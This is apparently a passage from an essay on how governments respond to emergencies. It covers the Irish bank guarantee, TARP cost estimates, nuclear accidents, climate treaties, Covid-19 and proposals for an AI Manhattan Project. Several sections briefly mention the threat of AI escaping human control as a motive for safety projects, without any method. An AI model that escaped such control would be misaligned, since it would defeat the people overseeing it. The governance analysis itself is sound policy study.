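The Irish government acted even faster and made an expensive mistake. On 29 September 2008 Irish shares fell by 13%, their largest one-day fall, according to RTÉ's *The Irish bank guarantees* (2009). The next morning the government announced that it would guarantee the deposits and borrowings of the main Irish banks. The guarantee ran for two years and eventually covered seven institutions. According to official figures in Oireachtas (2015), a parliamentary record, the amount guaranteed was €375 billion, about twice the country's annual output.

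Brian Lenihan, the finance minister, called the guarantee "the cheapest bailout in the world so far". The government planned to charge the banks for it and expected to make money (Slattery, *Banking crisis how the costs have evolved*). It believed the banks were sound and only short of cash, but their bad loans were far larger than it thought. A state agency later paid €31.8 billion for property loans on which the borrowers owed €74.4 billion.

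*Net cost of banking stabilisation measures*, by Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General, found that the state had put €66.8 billion into the banks. After share sales, fees and other income, the net cost of all the bank measures was about €45.7 billion at the end of 2021, or roughly €9,000 per resident. Two failed property lenders, Anglo Irish Bank and Irish Nationwide, accounted for €37.3 billion of the losses.

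The guarantee schemes made a profit on paper, because the banks paid €4.5 billion in fees and the state paid only about €1.1 billion in claims. Most of the cost came instead from capital injections. The government had promised to pay the banks' creditors, so it had to give the banks enough money to pay them.

Some of the €45.7 billion was unavoidable, because the banks had already made the bad loans and any government would have protected ordinary savers. But Ireland's guarantee also covered much of what the banks already owed, including debts to bondholders who could not have withdrawn their money early. The FDIC's guarantee of bank debt, by contrast, covered only new borrowing. If the Irish government had spent a few weeks inspecting the banks, perhaps under a narrower guarantee, investors might have borne more of the losses. In November 2010 the government had to seek emergency loans from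 the IMF and other European countries.

### Why estimates of the American cost disagree

TARP eventually paid out $444 billion. In its final report, the Congressional Budget Office (2024) put the net cost at $31 billion. Aid to banks and other financial firms gained $9 billion overall, despite a $15 billion loss on AIG. Aid to carmakers cost $12 billion and help for mortgage borrowers cost $31 billion, while other investments made a small gain. The office's estimate for the whole programme had been as high as $356 billion in April 2009, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO's Latest Estimate of TARP*.

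In *The financial crisis bailouts* (2019), the economist Deborah Lucas estimated the cost of the American rescues to be much higher, at $498 billion, or about 3.5% of GDP in 2009.

| | Result after the event | Lucas's estimate of cost around the time of the rescue |
|---|---|---|
| TARP | $31 billion cost | $90 billion |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | $58 billion gain by 2014 | $311 billion |
| Federal mortgage insurance, the Fed, the FDIC and a small-business fund | no single figure | $97 billion |
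| Total | | $498 billion |

Most of the difference arises because Lucas includes Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and several programmes that TARP did not pay for. The rest comes from when and how the cost is measured. Suppose a government pays 100 for shares in a failing bank, with an 80% chance of getting back 110 and a 20% chance of getting back 20. The average return is 92, so the government gives away 8 when it buys the shares. If the bank recovers, the accounts will later show a profit of 10. Lucas measures the expected loss at the time of purchase and adds a charge for risk, because the losses would probably arrive in a deep recession, when taxpayers could least afford them.

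Lucas's method is better for judging whether the decision was worth its cost, since nobody knew in 2008 that the banks would recover. The Congressional Budget Office's figure better measures what TARP finally cost, but it gives too favourable an impression of the rescue as a whole, because other federal support helped the same firms to repay. Some components of Lucas's estimate are rough. Its TARP figure, for instance, assumes $100 billion of spending beyond what the Treasury had paid out by the end of 2008.

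Neither estimate includes the cost of the recession or of any extra risks bankers may take because they expect another rescue. Lucas found that the main direct beneficiaries were those who had made uninsured, unsecured loans to large financial institutions, above all Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Shareholders in many of the rescued firms lost nearly all of their investment.

### A practised routine

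States have been intervening in banking crises for centuries. *Banking-Crisis Interventions Across Time and Space* (Metrick and Schmelzing, 2021) lists 1,946 interventions in 911 crises or possible crises across 143 countries. The first dates from AD 33, when the Roman Senate responded to a financial crisis with a commission and a cash payment for struggling debtors. The next are from the 1250s, when the authorities in Genoa closed several banks. Emergency lending is the most common type, at 29% of the total, followed by guarantees at 16% and capital injections at 15%. Since 2000, capital injections have made up more than a quarter of interventions.

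The database supports the view that officials in 2008 were adapting established practice, although the American programme was unusual in offering capital to healthy banks as well as weak ones. Because the database includes measures that failed, it is less biased toward successes than a list of famous rescues. But it cannot show how often states acted in time, because Metrick and Schmelzing found many of the possible crises by looking for interventions, and small events in poor countries are less likely to have left records.

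The routine has continued since. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, American authorities promised within two days to protect all its depositors.

### Years for reform

Governments took much longer to restrain the banks than to rescue them. The two main reforms were the Dodd–Frank Act, an American law covering much of the financial system, and Basel III, an international agreement on how much capital banks must hold.

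| Step | Time from Lehman's failure |
|---|---|
| Emergency loan to AIG | 1 day |
| TARP becomes law | 18 days |
| American capital injections announced | 29 days |
| Dodd–Frank becomes law, July 2010 | 22 months |
| Basel III rules published, December 2010 | 27 months |
| Banks must obey Dodd–Frank's limits on trading for their own profit, July 2015 | nearly 7 years |
| Basel III's main capital requirements apply in full, January 2019 | more than 10 years |

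Some of this delay was sensible. Basel III raised the minimum for the safest kind of capital from 2% to 4.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, and added a buffer of 2.5%. Banks that had to meet such a requirement during a recession would probably have lent less, so regulators phased it in. But part of the delay came from disagreement and lobbying. Dodd–Frank required a rule on bankers' pay by 2011, but regulators were still proposing versions of it in 2024. The final parts of Basel III date from 2017, and Britain has postponed most of its version until January 2027.

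Dodd–Frank also weakened one of the powers that had made the rescue fast. The Fed may now lend under section 13(3) only through a programme that is open to many firms and approved by the Treasury secretary. It may no longer use the section to save a single failing firm.

The rescue was easier than reform mainly because the banks wanted it. In 2007 Paulson asked banks to raise expensive capital from private investors, and most of those he spoke to in private resisted. In October 2008 he offered them cheaper capital from the state, and most of the nine chief executives he summoned needed little persuasion. Help for people who could not pay their mortgages came more slowly, because Congress did not want to reward borrowers whom voters saw as irresponsible. By late January 2009 the Treasury had put $194 billion into 317 banks, while the main programme for struggling homeowners began only in March.

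## 1979 to 2021: emergencies that brought weak, late or misdirected action

The atomic bomb, the war factories, the ozone treaty and the bank rescues are famous because the state eventually acted on a large scale. Other emergencies frightened just as many people, but the response was weak, late, or fast and misdirected.

### Three nuclear accidents

On 28 March 1979, a cooling failure and operator errors partly melted a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped, but some 140,000 people left their homes. Federal regulators rewrote their rules on operator training and emergency planning, according to the newsletter The Option Space. By December the industry had founded its own inspection body, which put pressure on weak plants by comparing them with the rest. According to Just Security, more than half of Americans had supported expanding nuclear power in the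 early 1970s, but support fell steeply after the accident. Regulators approved no new commercial reactors until 2012, although utilities had begun cancelling orders years before the accident.

Other governments sent observers and studied the American reports but did not negotiate a treaty. The accident had done no harm abroad, and the United States could correct the faults by itself.

The explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 spread fallout over much of Europe. The Soviet government did not disclose the accident until two days later, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, governments adopted two conventions in Vienna. One obliges a state to warn others promptly of an accident whose radiation may cross a border, and the other sets out how states request and provide help.

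The Option Space gives much of the credit to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which already employed nuclear experts and lawyers able to draft treaties. The Soviet Union was a member, so there was already a forum that both sides of the Cold War would trust. But the conventions were also easy to accept, because governments could sign them without closing reactors or meeting safety standards. A convention that sets out safety duties followed only in 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports, without penalties.

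In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The accident received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding IAEA action plan. Less fallout had reached other countries than after Chernobyl, and the 1986 conventions already covered notification. Switzerland later proposed a binding rule on reactor design but obtained only a declaration.

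Germany's response to Fukushima is a rare case of a state restricting a technology quickly. Within days the government ordered the oldest German reactors to shut down, and by the end of June parliament had voted to close all the rest by 2022. The country had a strong anti-nuclear movement and had passed a phase-out law in 2002, so a plan and political support for it already existed. The state later paid the owners about €2.4 billion in compensation. It is doubtful that Germany restricted the right technology, since its reactors faced no comparable tsunami risk and closing them meant burning more coal and gas than it otherwise would have.

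### A comparison of warning shots

In 2025 The Option Space compared Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone layer and Covid-19 to find out when a warning shot leads to an international agreement. It concluded that agreement is more likely under five conditions:

- a trusted institution with technical expertise already exists;
- the evidence about what caused the harm is unambiguous;
- the harm crosses borders;
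- governments' political incentives favour cooperation;
- a workable solution is ready.

These are plausible, but the method cannot establish them. The newsletter chose well-documented cases that people in AI governance already cite, though it included cases with different outcomes, which is better than studying only successes. Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 2⁵ = 32 ways, so four main cases leave at least 28 combinations unobserved. Chernobyl differed from Three Mile Island in its fallout abroad, the foreign pressure that followed and the gap in international law that it exposed, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of these differences.

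The person judging whether each condition was present already knew the outcome of each case, which makes it easy to find that solutions were "ready" wherever a treaty followed. In the ozone case, for example, The Option Space treats DuPont as already having profitable substitutes for CFCs, although the most promising ones were still years from the market. The newsletter describes its findings as a rough map and says they cannot be used to predict.

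Different cases might also have changed the list. *Warning Shots* discusses Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of October 1957, which harmed nobody but frightened Americans who had barely noticed earlier Soviet advances. Within ten months the United States had created NASA, and a space race resulted. People also tend to forget successful prevention. Before 2000, programmers repaired much of the software that stored years as two digits. *Pandemic Ethics* (2020) points out that many people now think this "Y2K" problem was a hoax, although some of the remaining faults disabled spy satellites and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong test results.

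The think tank Chatham House made a similar comparison of the 2008 financial crisis, Covid-19 and WannaCry, a malicious program that locked computers and demanded a ransom. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017 and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain then centralised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally because no institution had jurisdiction. Like the earlier comparison, Chatham House's stresses existing institutions and an agreed cause. It adds two other factors, harm that falls on all the major powers alike and authority concentrated in a few hands. The two comparisons support each other only weakly, since both rely on a few hand-picked cases and both include Covid-19. The study of natural disasters in 85 countries, which did not choose its cases for their fame, found almost no link between shocks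 and reform.

### Climate change: a long warning without a trigger

In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. Later research narrowed that range. Governments therefore had a steadier forecast than for ozone, where the Academy's estimates rose and fell. They adopted the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty to require cuts in greenhouse gases, in December 1997, and it took effect in 2005, about 26 years after the warning. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1990.

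The Kyoto Protocol set the United States a target of reducing its emissions to 7% below the 1990 level by 2008–2012, but set no targets for developing countries. In July 1997, before the protocol was adopted, the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty of that kind. President Clinton never submitted the protocol for Senate approval, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* explained the contrast with the ozone treaty using estimates by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. The figures are in billions of dollars and count only effects on the United States.

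| | All parties follow Kyoto | The United States makes its cuts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 12 | about 0 |
| Costs | 325 | 325 |
| Net result | −313 | −325 |

On these figures, each dollar spent on Kyoto would have returned about four cents, whereas each dollar spent on the ozone cuts returned about $65 even if the United States acted alone. Kyoto's benefits were small partly because the treaty covered only some countries for five years and would barely have slowed warming. Poorer and hotter countries also expected worse damage than the United States did.

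The result also depends on the discount rate, which sets how much future damage counts today. At 5% a year, $100 of damage a century from now is worth about 76 cents today. At 1.4%, close to the rate in the British government's Stern Review of 2006, it is worth about $25. Stern concluded that strong early action would cost much less than the damage it would prevent. So the table explains well why American politicians rejected Kyoto, but it does not show that they were right to do so little about the climate.

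The climate problem lacked most of what had helped with ozone. Almost everyone burns fossil fuels, so a list of 15 manufacturers could not cover the sources of emissions. Substitutes were expensive in 1997, and oil and coal companies could not expect to dominate solar power the way DuPont could expect to sell new refrigerants. The Kyoto Protocol also had no trade sanctions to keep members in, and Canada, which was far above its target, announced in 2011 that it would withdraw.

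Climate change also had no single trigger. Heatwaves and floods made the danger more vivid, but such events had happened before, and scientists could usually say only that warming had made a particular one more likely. The United States finally passed a large climate law in August 2022. It mostly subsidised clean energy, and Congress cut back many of the subsidies in July 2025.

### September 11 and the invasion of Iraq

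After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress authorised military force within a week, and the United States began bombing Afghanistan on 7 October. The UN Security Council ordered every member state to make financing terrorism a crime 17 days after the attacks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites this response and American–Soviet cooperation after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as signs that a big enough threat can bring rivals together quickly, at least if they can verify each other's conduct.

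The shock of the September 11 attacks also helped to cause the disastrous US invasion of Iraq in March 2003, although Iraq had played no part in the attacks. The Bush administration argued that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction and might pass them to terrorists, but inspectors later found no stockpiles.

Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has used the invasion of Iraq to consider how governments might react to an AI disaster. Before the September 11 attacks, several factions competed to influence American foreign policy. The State Department was wary of acting without allies, other officials were more interested in Russia and China, and one faction had been calling for the overthrow of Iraq's government since the late 1990s. The attacks seemed to confirm that faction's general view that hostile states were a danger, so it became dominant. The public did not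 demand an invasion until the administration began to argue for one.

Shlegeris infers that an AI catastrophe short of extinction could lead to drastic policies that have little to do with the catastrophe. If somebody used AI to commit mass murder, for example, people who mainly fear AI escaping human control might gain influence, and they might then choose bad policies or carry them out badly. Shlegeris adds that officials responding to September 11 were at least looking ahead to worse attacks, since Vice President Dick Cheney was particularly afraid of terrorists with smallpox.

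The analogy is good evidence that officials can respond to a shock by acting against a different danger, which a purely reactive government would never do. It is less encouraging for supporters of restraint, because the faction that won in 2001 held senior posts and wanted to use American power abroad against a much weaker country, while a faction that wanted to stop AI development would have to restrain some of the richest American companies. Having a plan also did not guarantee that it would be used, since the State Department had organised detailed studies of how to govern Iraq after the war and the Pentagon largely ignored them.

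### Covid-19: the lost weeks

Experts had warned for years of a new respiratory pandemic, and SARS, caused by a coronavirus related to the one that causes COVID-19, had spread to several countries in 2003. China reported a cluster of pneumonia cases on 31 December 2019, and scientists published the genome of the new virus on 11 January. On 30 January the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency. Most Western governments then did little for over a month. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026) cites the later verdict that February 2020 was "a lost month".

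A month matters a great deal in an epidemic. If infections double every three days, ten doublings in 30 days multiply them by 1,024. The danger was easy to underestimate, since even 20 known cases could mean thousands a month later.

The United States lost much of February 2020 because it could not find its COVID-19 cases. In the first week of the month, its public health agency, the CDC, sent test kits to state laboratories, most of which soon found that one component gave unreliable results. Hospitals and universities could have used their own tests, but the government's emergency declaration meant they now needed authorisation from the drug regulator, the FDA, which in practice had not required this in normal times. The FDA relaxed the policy on 29 February. By then the CDC had tested only about 500 people, while South Korea was testing more than 10,000 a day.

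After a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, South Korea changed its law so that regulators could approve tests quickly in an emergency. Officials met test manufacturers in late January 2020 and approved the first commercial kit on 4 February, the day the FDA authorised the faulty CDC test. Both governments had standing authority to act, but South Korea used it to involve companies, while American rules prevented laboratories from taking part. The philosopher Maarten Boudry notes that Singapore and Taiwan had also prepared after earlier epidemics. These cases are some of the best evidence that warning shots can lead governments to prepare, though it was mostly the countries that had been hit that did so.

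The American government moved fast once hospitals were filling up. President Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March and two weeks later signed a relief law worth about $2.2 trillion, which had passed the Senate 96 to 0. The law was a rescue, much larger than the one in 2008.

### Operation Warp Speed

On 15 May 2020 the administration announced Operation Warp Speed, a joint programme of the health and defence departments to produce a vaccine by January. Developers normally finish each stage of testing before they pay for the next, and build large factories only once they are confident the product works. Warp Speed paid for factories and the first doses while the trials were still running, and the government would throw the doses away if a vaccine failed. The vaccines still went through large trials, so the extra risk was mainly to public money.

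The programme backed six vaccines, two from each of three technologies. If each had an independent 40% chance of success, the probability that all six would fail was 0.6⁶, or under 5%. The true figure was higher, because all six trained the immune system on the same viral protein and might have failed together. The approach resembles Leslie Groves's decision to build several kinds of plant for the atomic bomb at once.

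Advance purchases removed another risk, that a company would develop a vaccine and have no buyer. In July the government promised Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, payable only if the FDA authorised the vaccine and the company delivered. Pfizer took no federal money for development, while Moderna received money for both development and doses. Officials also used the Defense Production Act to put the companies' orders for scarce supplies ahead of others.

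On 9 November Pfizer announced that its vaccine worked, and the FDA authorised it on 11 December, just under seven months after the programme began. By the end of 2020 the government had committed about $18 billion to the programme, less than 1% of the cost of the March relief law. The pandemic was costing so much each month that the programme would have been worth the money even if it had saved only a few weeks.

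The programme began with large advantages. Researchers had spent decades on messenger RNA, the method behind the first two authorised vaccines, and had learned from SARS and MERS which viral protein to target. Moderna had started human trials in March, before the programme existed. Distribution went worse than production. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million Americans by the end of December, but fewer than 3 million had received a dose by then. Abroad, wealthy countries bought so much of the early supply that COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, fell well short of its aims.

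### Preventing the next pandemic

Efforts to prevent another pandemic have moved far more slowly. Some scientists do *gain-of-function research*, which gives a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily. The origin of Covid-19 remains disputed, and a laboratory accident is one possibility. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Will there be warning shots?* that even a small chance that an accident caused the pandemic should have been enough to end the riskiest experiments, which few scientists perform. In August 2025 they wrote that the work was continuing largely unrestrained.

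That is now partly out of date. President Trump ordered a pause on some federally funded projects in 2025, and in the summer of 2026 the White House issued a fuller policy. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), the government will no longer fund seven kinds of experiment, including work that makes a pathogen more transmissible or revives an extinct one. An independent board will review doubtful cases, and violators can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

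The policy does not yet cover privately funded work, and extending it to such work would require a new law. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules dislike the policy's vague wording. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long called for stricter oversight, thinks it could be either too lax or too strict. About half of the 40 projects paused in 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. More than six years after the pandemic began, the United States has restrained some dangerous research by the fairly easy method of withdrawing its own money.

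The international effort is not finished either. WHO's members agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a treaty, and adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. They left the hardest part for later, an annex on how countries share samples of dangerous pathogens and who receives the resulting vaccines. Countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is complete, and negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline for it (WHO, 2026). In September 2026 they were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential" (Ramakrishnan, 2026), and one of the agreement's architects warned against losing momentum (Health Policy Watch, 2026). The new target is May 2027, which members reaffirmed in November. The treaty will have no direct means of enforcement and will probably lack the United States, which left the negotiations in January 2025.

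### Opposite lessons for AI

Many people think a "slow takeoff", in which AI transforms the economy over several years, would be safer than a sudden change, because society could learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree in time that there was a problem. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, argued in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020) that Covid-19 had offered all three opportunities and that most institutions had wasted them. They had failed even to stockpile masks against a familiar kind of danger, so she thought they would probably do worse against a less tangible one such as AI.

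Several commenters disputed the analogy. One pointed out that most institutions had acted within about two months, which was too slow for a virus but might be quick enough for AI if the important decisions took years. Another compared the pandemic to a *fast* takeoff, because the virus had no effect on daily life until early 2020, whereas people would see AI doing valuable work long before it became dangerous. Krakovna answered that the response during 2020 resembled a takeoff lasting months, and that the relevant evidence about a slow one was the lack of preparation in the years before. That seems right, because the two months are counted from the trigger, and Krakovna's complaint was mainly about the time from the warning. In a later comment, Krakovna was a little more hopeful because governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus.

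*Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* (June 2020) drew nearly the opposite lesson. It agreed that planning had been dreadful but noted that many observers, including British government advisers, had underestimated how strongly people would eventually react. They had doubted that Western countries would impose lockdowns or that citizens would obey them. The essay called this strong, late reaction the "Morituri Nolumus Mori" effect, Latin for "we who are about to die don't want to".

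Its evidence was the reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. Without precautions, R was between 3 and 4, and European lockdowns reduced it to between 0.6 and 0.8. In the United States, which had less of a plan, R stayed close to 1, apparently because people took more care when cases rose and less when they fell.

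The essay noted that this brake has limits. A drop in R from 3.5 to 0.7 is a fivefold cut. If each case had initially led to 8 others, the same cut would have left R at 1.6, and the epidemic would have kept growing. The death toll was also higher than many forecasters expected in mid-2020. Chatham House cites estimates of 19 to 36 million excess deaths, still far below one early prediction of at least 190 million.

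A reply to the essay identified what is probably the analogy's main weakness. People who stayed at home protected themselves as well as others, so even selfish people had a reason to do it. A company that pauses its AI research bears the loss itself, while most of the safety goes to everyone else. In this respect lockdowns are closer to the ozone treaty, where a country gained even by cutting emissions alone, than to Kyoto.

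People may also disagree about whether they have received a warning at all. The writer Gwern, quoted in a discussion of *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry*, objects that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation", because one person may be alarmed by what another considers a minor bug. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* adds that investigators might never learn whether AI had helped somebody create a pandemic, since they still cannot settle the origins of Covid-19 or the 1918 influenza. CNAS's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025) warns instead that a single AI disaster could turn the public against the technology, as happened with nuclear power, and cause the United States to lose its lead. It argues for safety measures partly because they would protect the industry.

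### What the failures have in common

| Trigger | Action | Time from trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Two conventions on warning and help | 5 months |
| September 11, 2001 | UN order against financing terrorism | 17 days |
| September 11, 2001 | Invasion of Iraq | 18 months |
| Fukushima, March 2011 | German vote to close all reactors | under 4 months |
| WHO emergency, January 2020 | American relief law | 8 weeks |
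| WHO emergency, January 2020 | First vaccine authorised in the United States | just over 10 months |
| WHO emergency, January 2020 | Pandemic Agreement adopted, but not open for signature | more than 5 years |
| WHO emergency, January 2020 | American funding ban on some pathogen research | about 6½ years |

No single missing feature explains all the failures. Officials misjudged the threat in Iraq and in February 2020, but the warnings about climate change were steady for decades. The WHO and the CDC were established institutions with experts and plans, but they did not prevent a poor early response to the pandemic.

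The slow responses mostly required somebody to make a sacrifice now for a benefit that would come later or go largely to others, as with cutting emissions, sharing vaccines and giving up risky experiments. The faster ones paid firms to build something, supported people in distress, attacked an enemy or required little of governments. Lockdowns required enormous sacrifices, but from people who feared for their own lives at the time. Germany's closure of its reactors is the clearest exception, and a popular movement and an earlier law supported it.

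Governments in a hurry also tended to use whatever was already available, whether or not it suited the problem. After Chernobyl they turned to an agency that could draft treaties, in 2001 to an old argument for overthrowing the government of Iraq, and in 2020 to years of vaccine research.

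## 2019 to 2026: calls for a Manhattan Project for AI

By 2019, calls for a crash programme to develop AI were common enough that two academics published an objection to them. *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (Martin and Halina, 2019) cites a former official of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, who thought such a programme would probably be necessary to create a machine as competent as a three-year-old. Later proposals aimed much higher, and their purposes differ so much that calling them all Manhattan Projects is misleading.

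Some people expect or want the American government to build very powerful AI before China does. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted such a project in *The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended one in its *2024 Report to Congress*. Samuel Hammond's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), written for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, instead called for a government project to learn how to control AI. In November 2025 President Trump compared the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research, to the Manhattan Project.

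| | What it would build | Who would run it | Threat it names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's forecast | Superintelligence | The government and the leading AI companies, perhaps through defence contracts | Chinese spying and a Chinese lead; company heads with too much power |
| The Commission's recommendation | AI that matches or beats humans at every mental task | The executive branch, through contracts with private companies | China getting there first |
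| Hammond's safety project | Secure government data centres for testing dangerous models | The Energy Department or another civilian agency | AI escaping human control; an arms race between companies |
| Genesis Mission | Supercomputers, data and AI tools for scientists | The Energy Department, with the president's science adviser | Losing a global race for leadership in AI |

### The case for a race

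Aschenbrenner expects the US government to respond to AI as it did to Covid-19, doing little for too long and then a great deal at once. In his forecast, AI starts to automate software engineering and other office work around 2027, and officials see frightening demonstrations of AI hacking or helping with biological weapons. The leading companies then merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers move to a secure site, and Congress provides trillions of dollars. He expects the project to be under way by 2027 or 2028. He says this is mainly a prediction, but he also argues that start-ups could not protect their models from Chinese spies and should not control such a powerful technology.

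He does not expect the government to act on time, and he mentions Leo Szilard's belief that officials' slowness set the atomic project back at least a year. But in both of his precedents, Covid-19 and the Second World War, the United States did eventually act on a huge scale.

*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* disputes the forecast and compares AI with electricity, aerospace and the internet. A commenter replied that those industries, unlike AI, had no single component worth stealing. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, has the model. This is a good reason to expect the government to help protect AI companies, but protecting a company's secrets requires much less government control than running the company. In late 2026 the leading developers were still private competitors, although Aschenbrenner's forecast extends to 2028.

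The Commission put its proposal first among 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk. It called for a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains. Congress would give the executive branch money and broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The Pentagon would give AI supplies its highest priority rating, which derives from the one Leslie Groves used. The Commission did not work out an investment plan.

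*The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, from the think tank CSIS, proposes a more limited role for the state. The Army would help build and guard data centres and power plants, as it built the secret towns of the 1940s, and a network of firms would do most of the innovation.

### A project for safety

Hammond's project would force the leading companies to work together on safety, under officials from the Energy Department or a similar agency. The officials would sort research into three tiers. Companies could freely continue low-risk work, which covered nearly all their existing products. For models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, they would have to disclose their plans confidentially and accept outside audits. They could do the riskiest training only in government data centres with no internet connection. Outside scientists would also get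 access to large models to study how the models work.

The plan was an alternative to a pause. Hammond wanted the government to train models much more powerful than companies could profitably build, including some that might be dangerous, to learn years in advance how they would behave. He accepted that this could produce an uncontrollable superintelligence, but preferred to run that risk under controlled conditions.

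Hammond thought several billion dollars would be enough for a government project to get far ahead of the companies, since GPT-4 had cost at most $200 million to train. That was reasonable in 2023, but companies now spend so much that a few billion dollars would not let the government see new capabilities before they do. The rest of the plan has held up better, because a government can require tests and secure sites without being ahead.

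### The Genesis Mission

In his executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), Trump called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". He directed the Energy Department to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers with federal scientific data, so that scientists could train specialised models and use AI agents to run experiments. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 problems in areas such as nuclear fusion and critical materials, and 270 days to try to demonstrate a working platform on one of them. The order set no budget, as Scientific American's *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data* pointed out, and came amid large cuts to federal research grants.

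A year later the mission had 297 research projects at 369 institutions, and its first supercomputer had come online, according to the department's fact sheet *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft offered about $468 million for Genesis-related work. Federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion and industry $2.5 billion, much of it in computing and access to models. Darío Gil, the mission's director, described it as a "decade-long endeavor" limited by its funding. He also denied reports that his office was diverting research money to the mission, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year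 In* (Zhang, 2026).

Li (2025), in *America's Genesis Mission*, calls the Manhattan label "little more than a political rallying point". Li, who works at a Chinese institute for international relations, argues that the bomb required a single breakthrough, whereas AI for science depends on steady improvements across many organisations. The budget supports this judgement, although a Chinese analyst has reasons to play down an American programme. Roosevelt could conceal the cost of the atomic bomb in a war budget, while Gil has to persuade Congress to fund Genesis every year. Genesis may be a good science programme, but it does not build a frontier model before the companies do or restrain anyone else from building one.

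### How big a project could get

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, made the most careful estimate of what a national race could achieve. Writing for the research group Epoch AI, they imagined that the government would pool the country's AI chips and spend a similar share of the economy to past crash programmes. The Manhattan Project's peak of 0.4% of GDP would be about $122 billion a year today. They also used a higher figure of 0.8%, or $244 billion, which was NASA's share at the height of the Apollo programme. (The Congressional Research Service's figure of 0.4% for Apollo is lower because it leaves out the rest of NASA.)

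They wanted to know how much *compute*, or computing work, this could buy for training one model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single piece of arithmetic. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The government spends $244 billion a year for three years, and 80% of it goes on hardware.
2. Each year a dollar buys 30% more computing power than the year before. The three years are therefore worth 1 + 1.3 + 1.69 = 3.99 years of spending at today's prices, or about $780 billion of hardware.
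3. A dollar spent on Nvidia's H100 chip buys about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second, so the hardware could perform about 1.7 × 10²² per second.
4. The chips run for 100 days at 40% of that speed, but with less precise arithmetic that doubles it. The total is about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

Berg and Ho also projected Nvidia's sales and arrived at the equivalent of 27 million H100s, enough for a somewhat larger training run. Their final estimate was a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about 500 times the size of the largest run known when they wrote and 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. That was roughly two years ahead of the existing trend.

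Electricity might have limited the project. At full load, 27 million of today's H100s would draw more than 34 gigawatts. Berg and Ho reduced this to 7.4 gigawatts, compared with the 5.7 gigawatts New York City uses on average. They counted only 40% of the full load, because they expected the chips to run at 40% utilisation, and they assumed newer chips would do the same work with about half the power. They thought the supply was manageable, because power companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027 and the government could use the Defense Production Act to give the project's orders priority. But their figure may be too low, because a chip doing 40% of its maximum arithmetic can still draw most of its maximum power.

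Berg and Ho's assumption about money, which looked bold in 2025, now looks modest. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned up to $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to figures in Fortune's "Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree..." (October 2026). That is three times Berg and Ho's $244 billion, and about 2.4% of the GDP their figures imply. Some of it pays for warehouses, buildings and sites abroad, but even a third of the total would match NASA's share of GDP in the Apollo years. Nvidia's data-centre revenue had also reached about $108 billion a quarter by November 2026, according to Xinhua's "Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth". If American buyers accounted for just over half of that, they would be spending the $230 billion a year that Berg and Ho projected.

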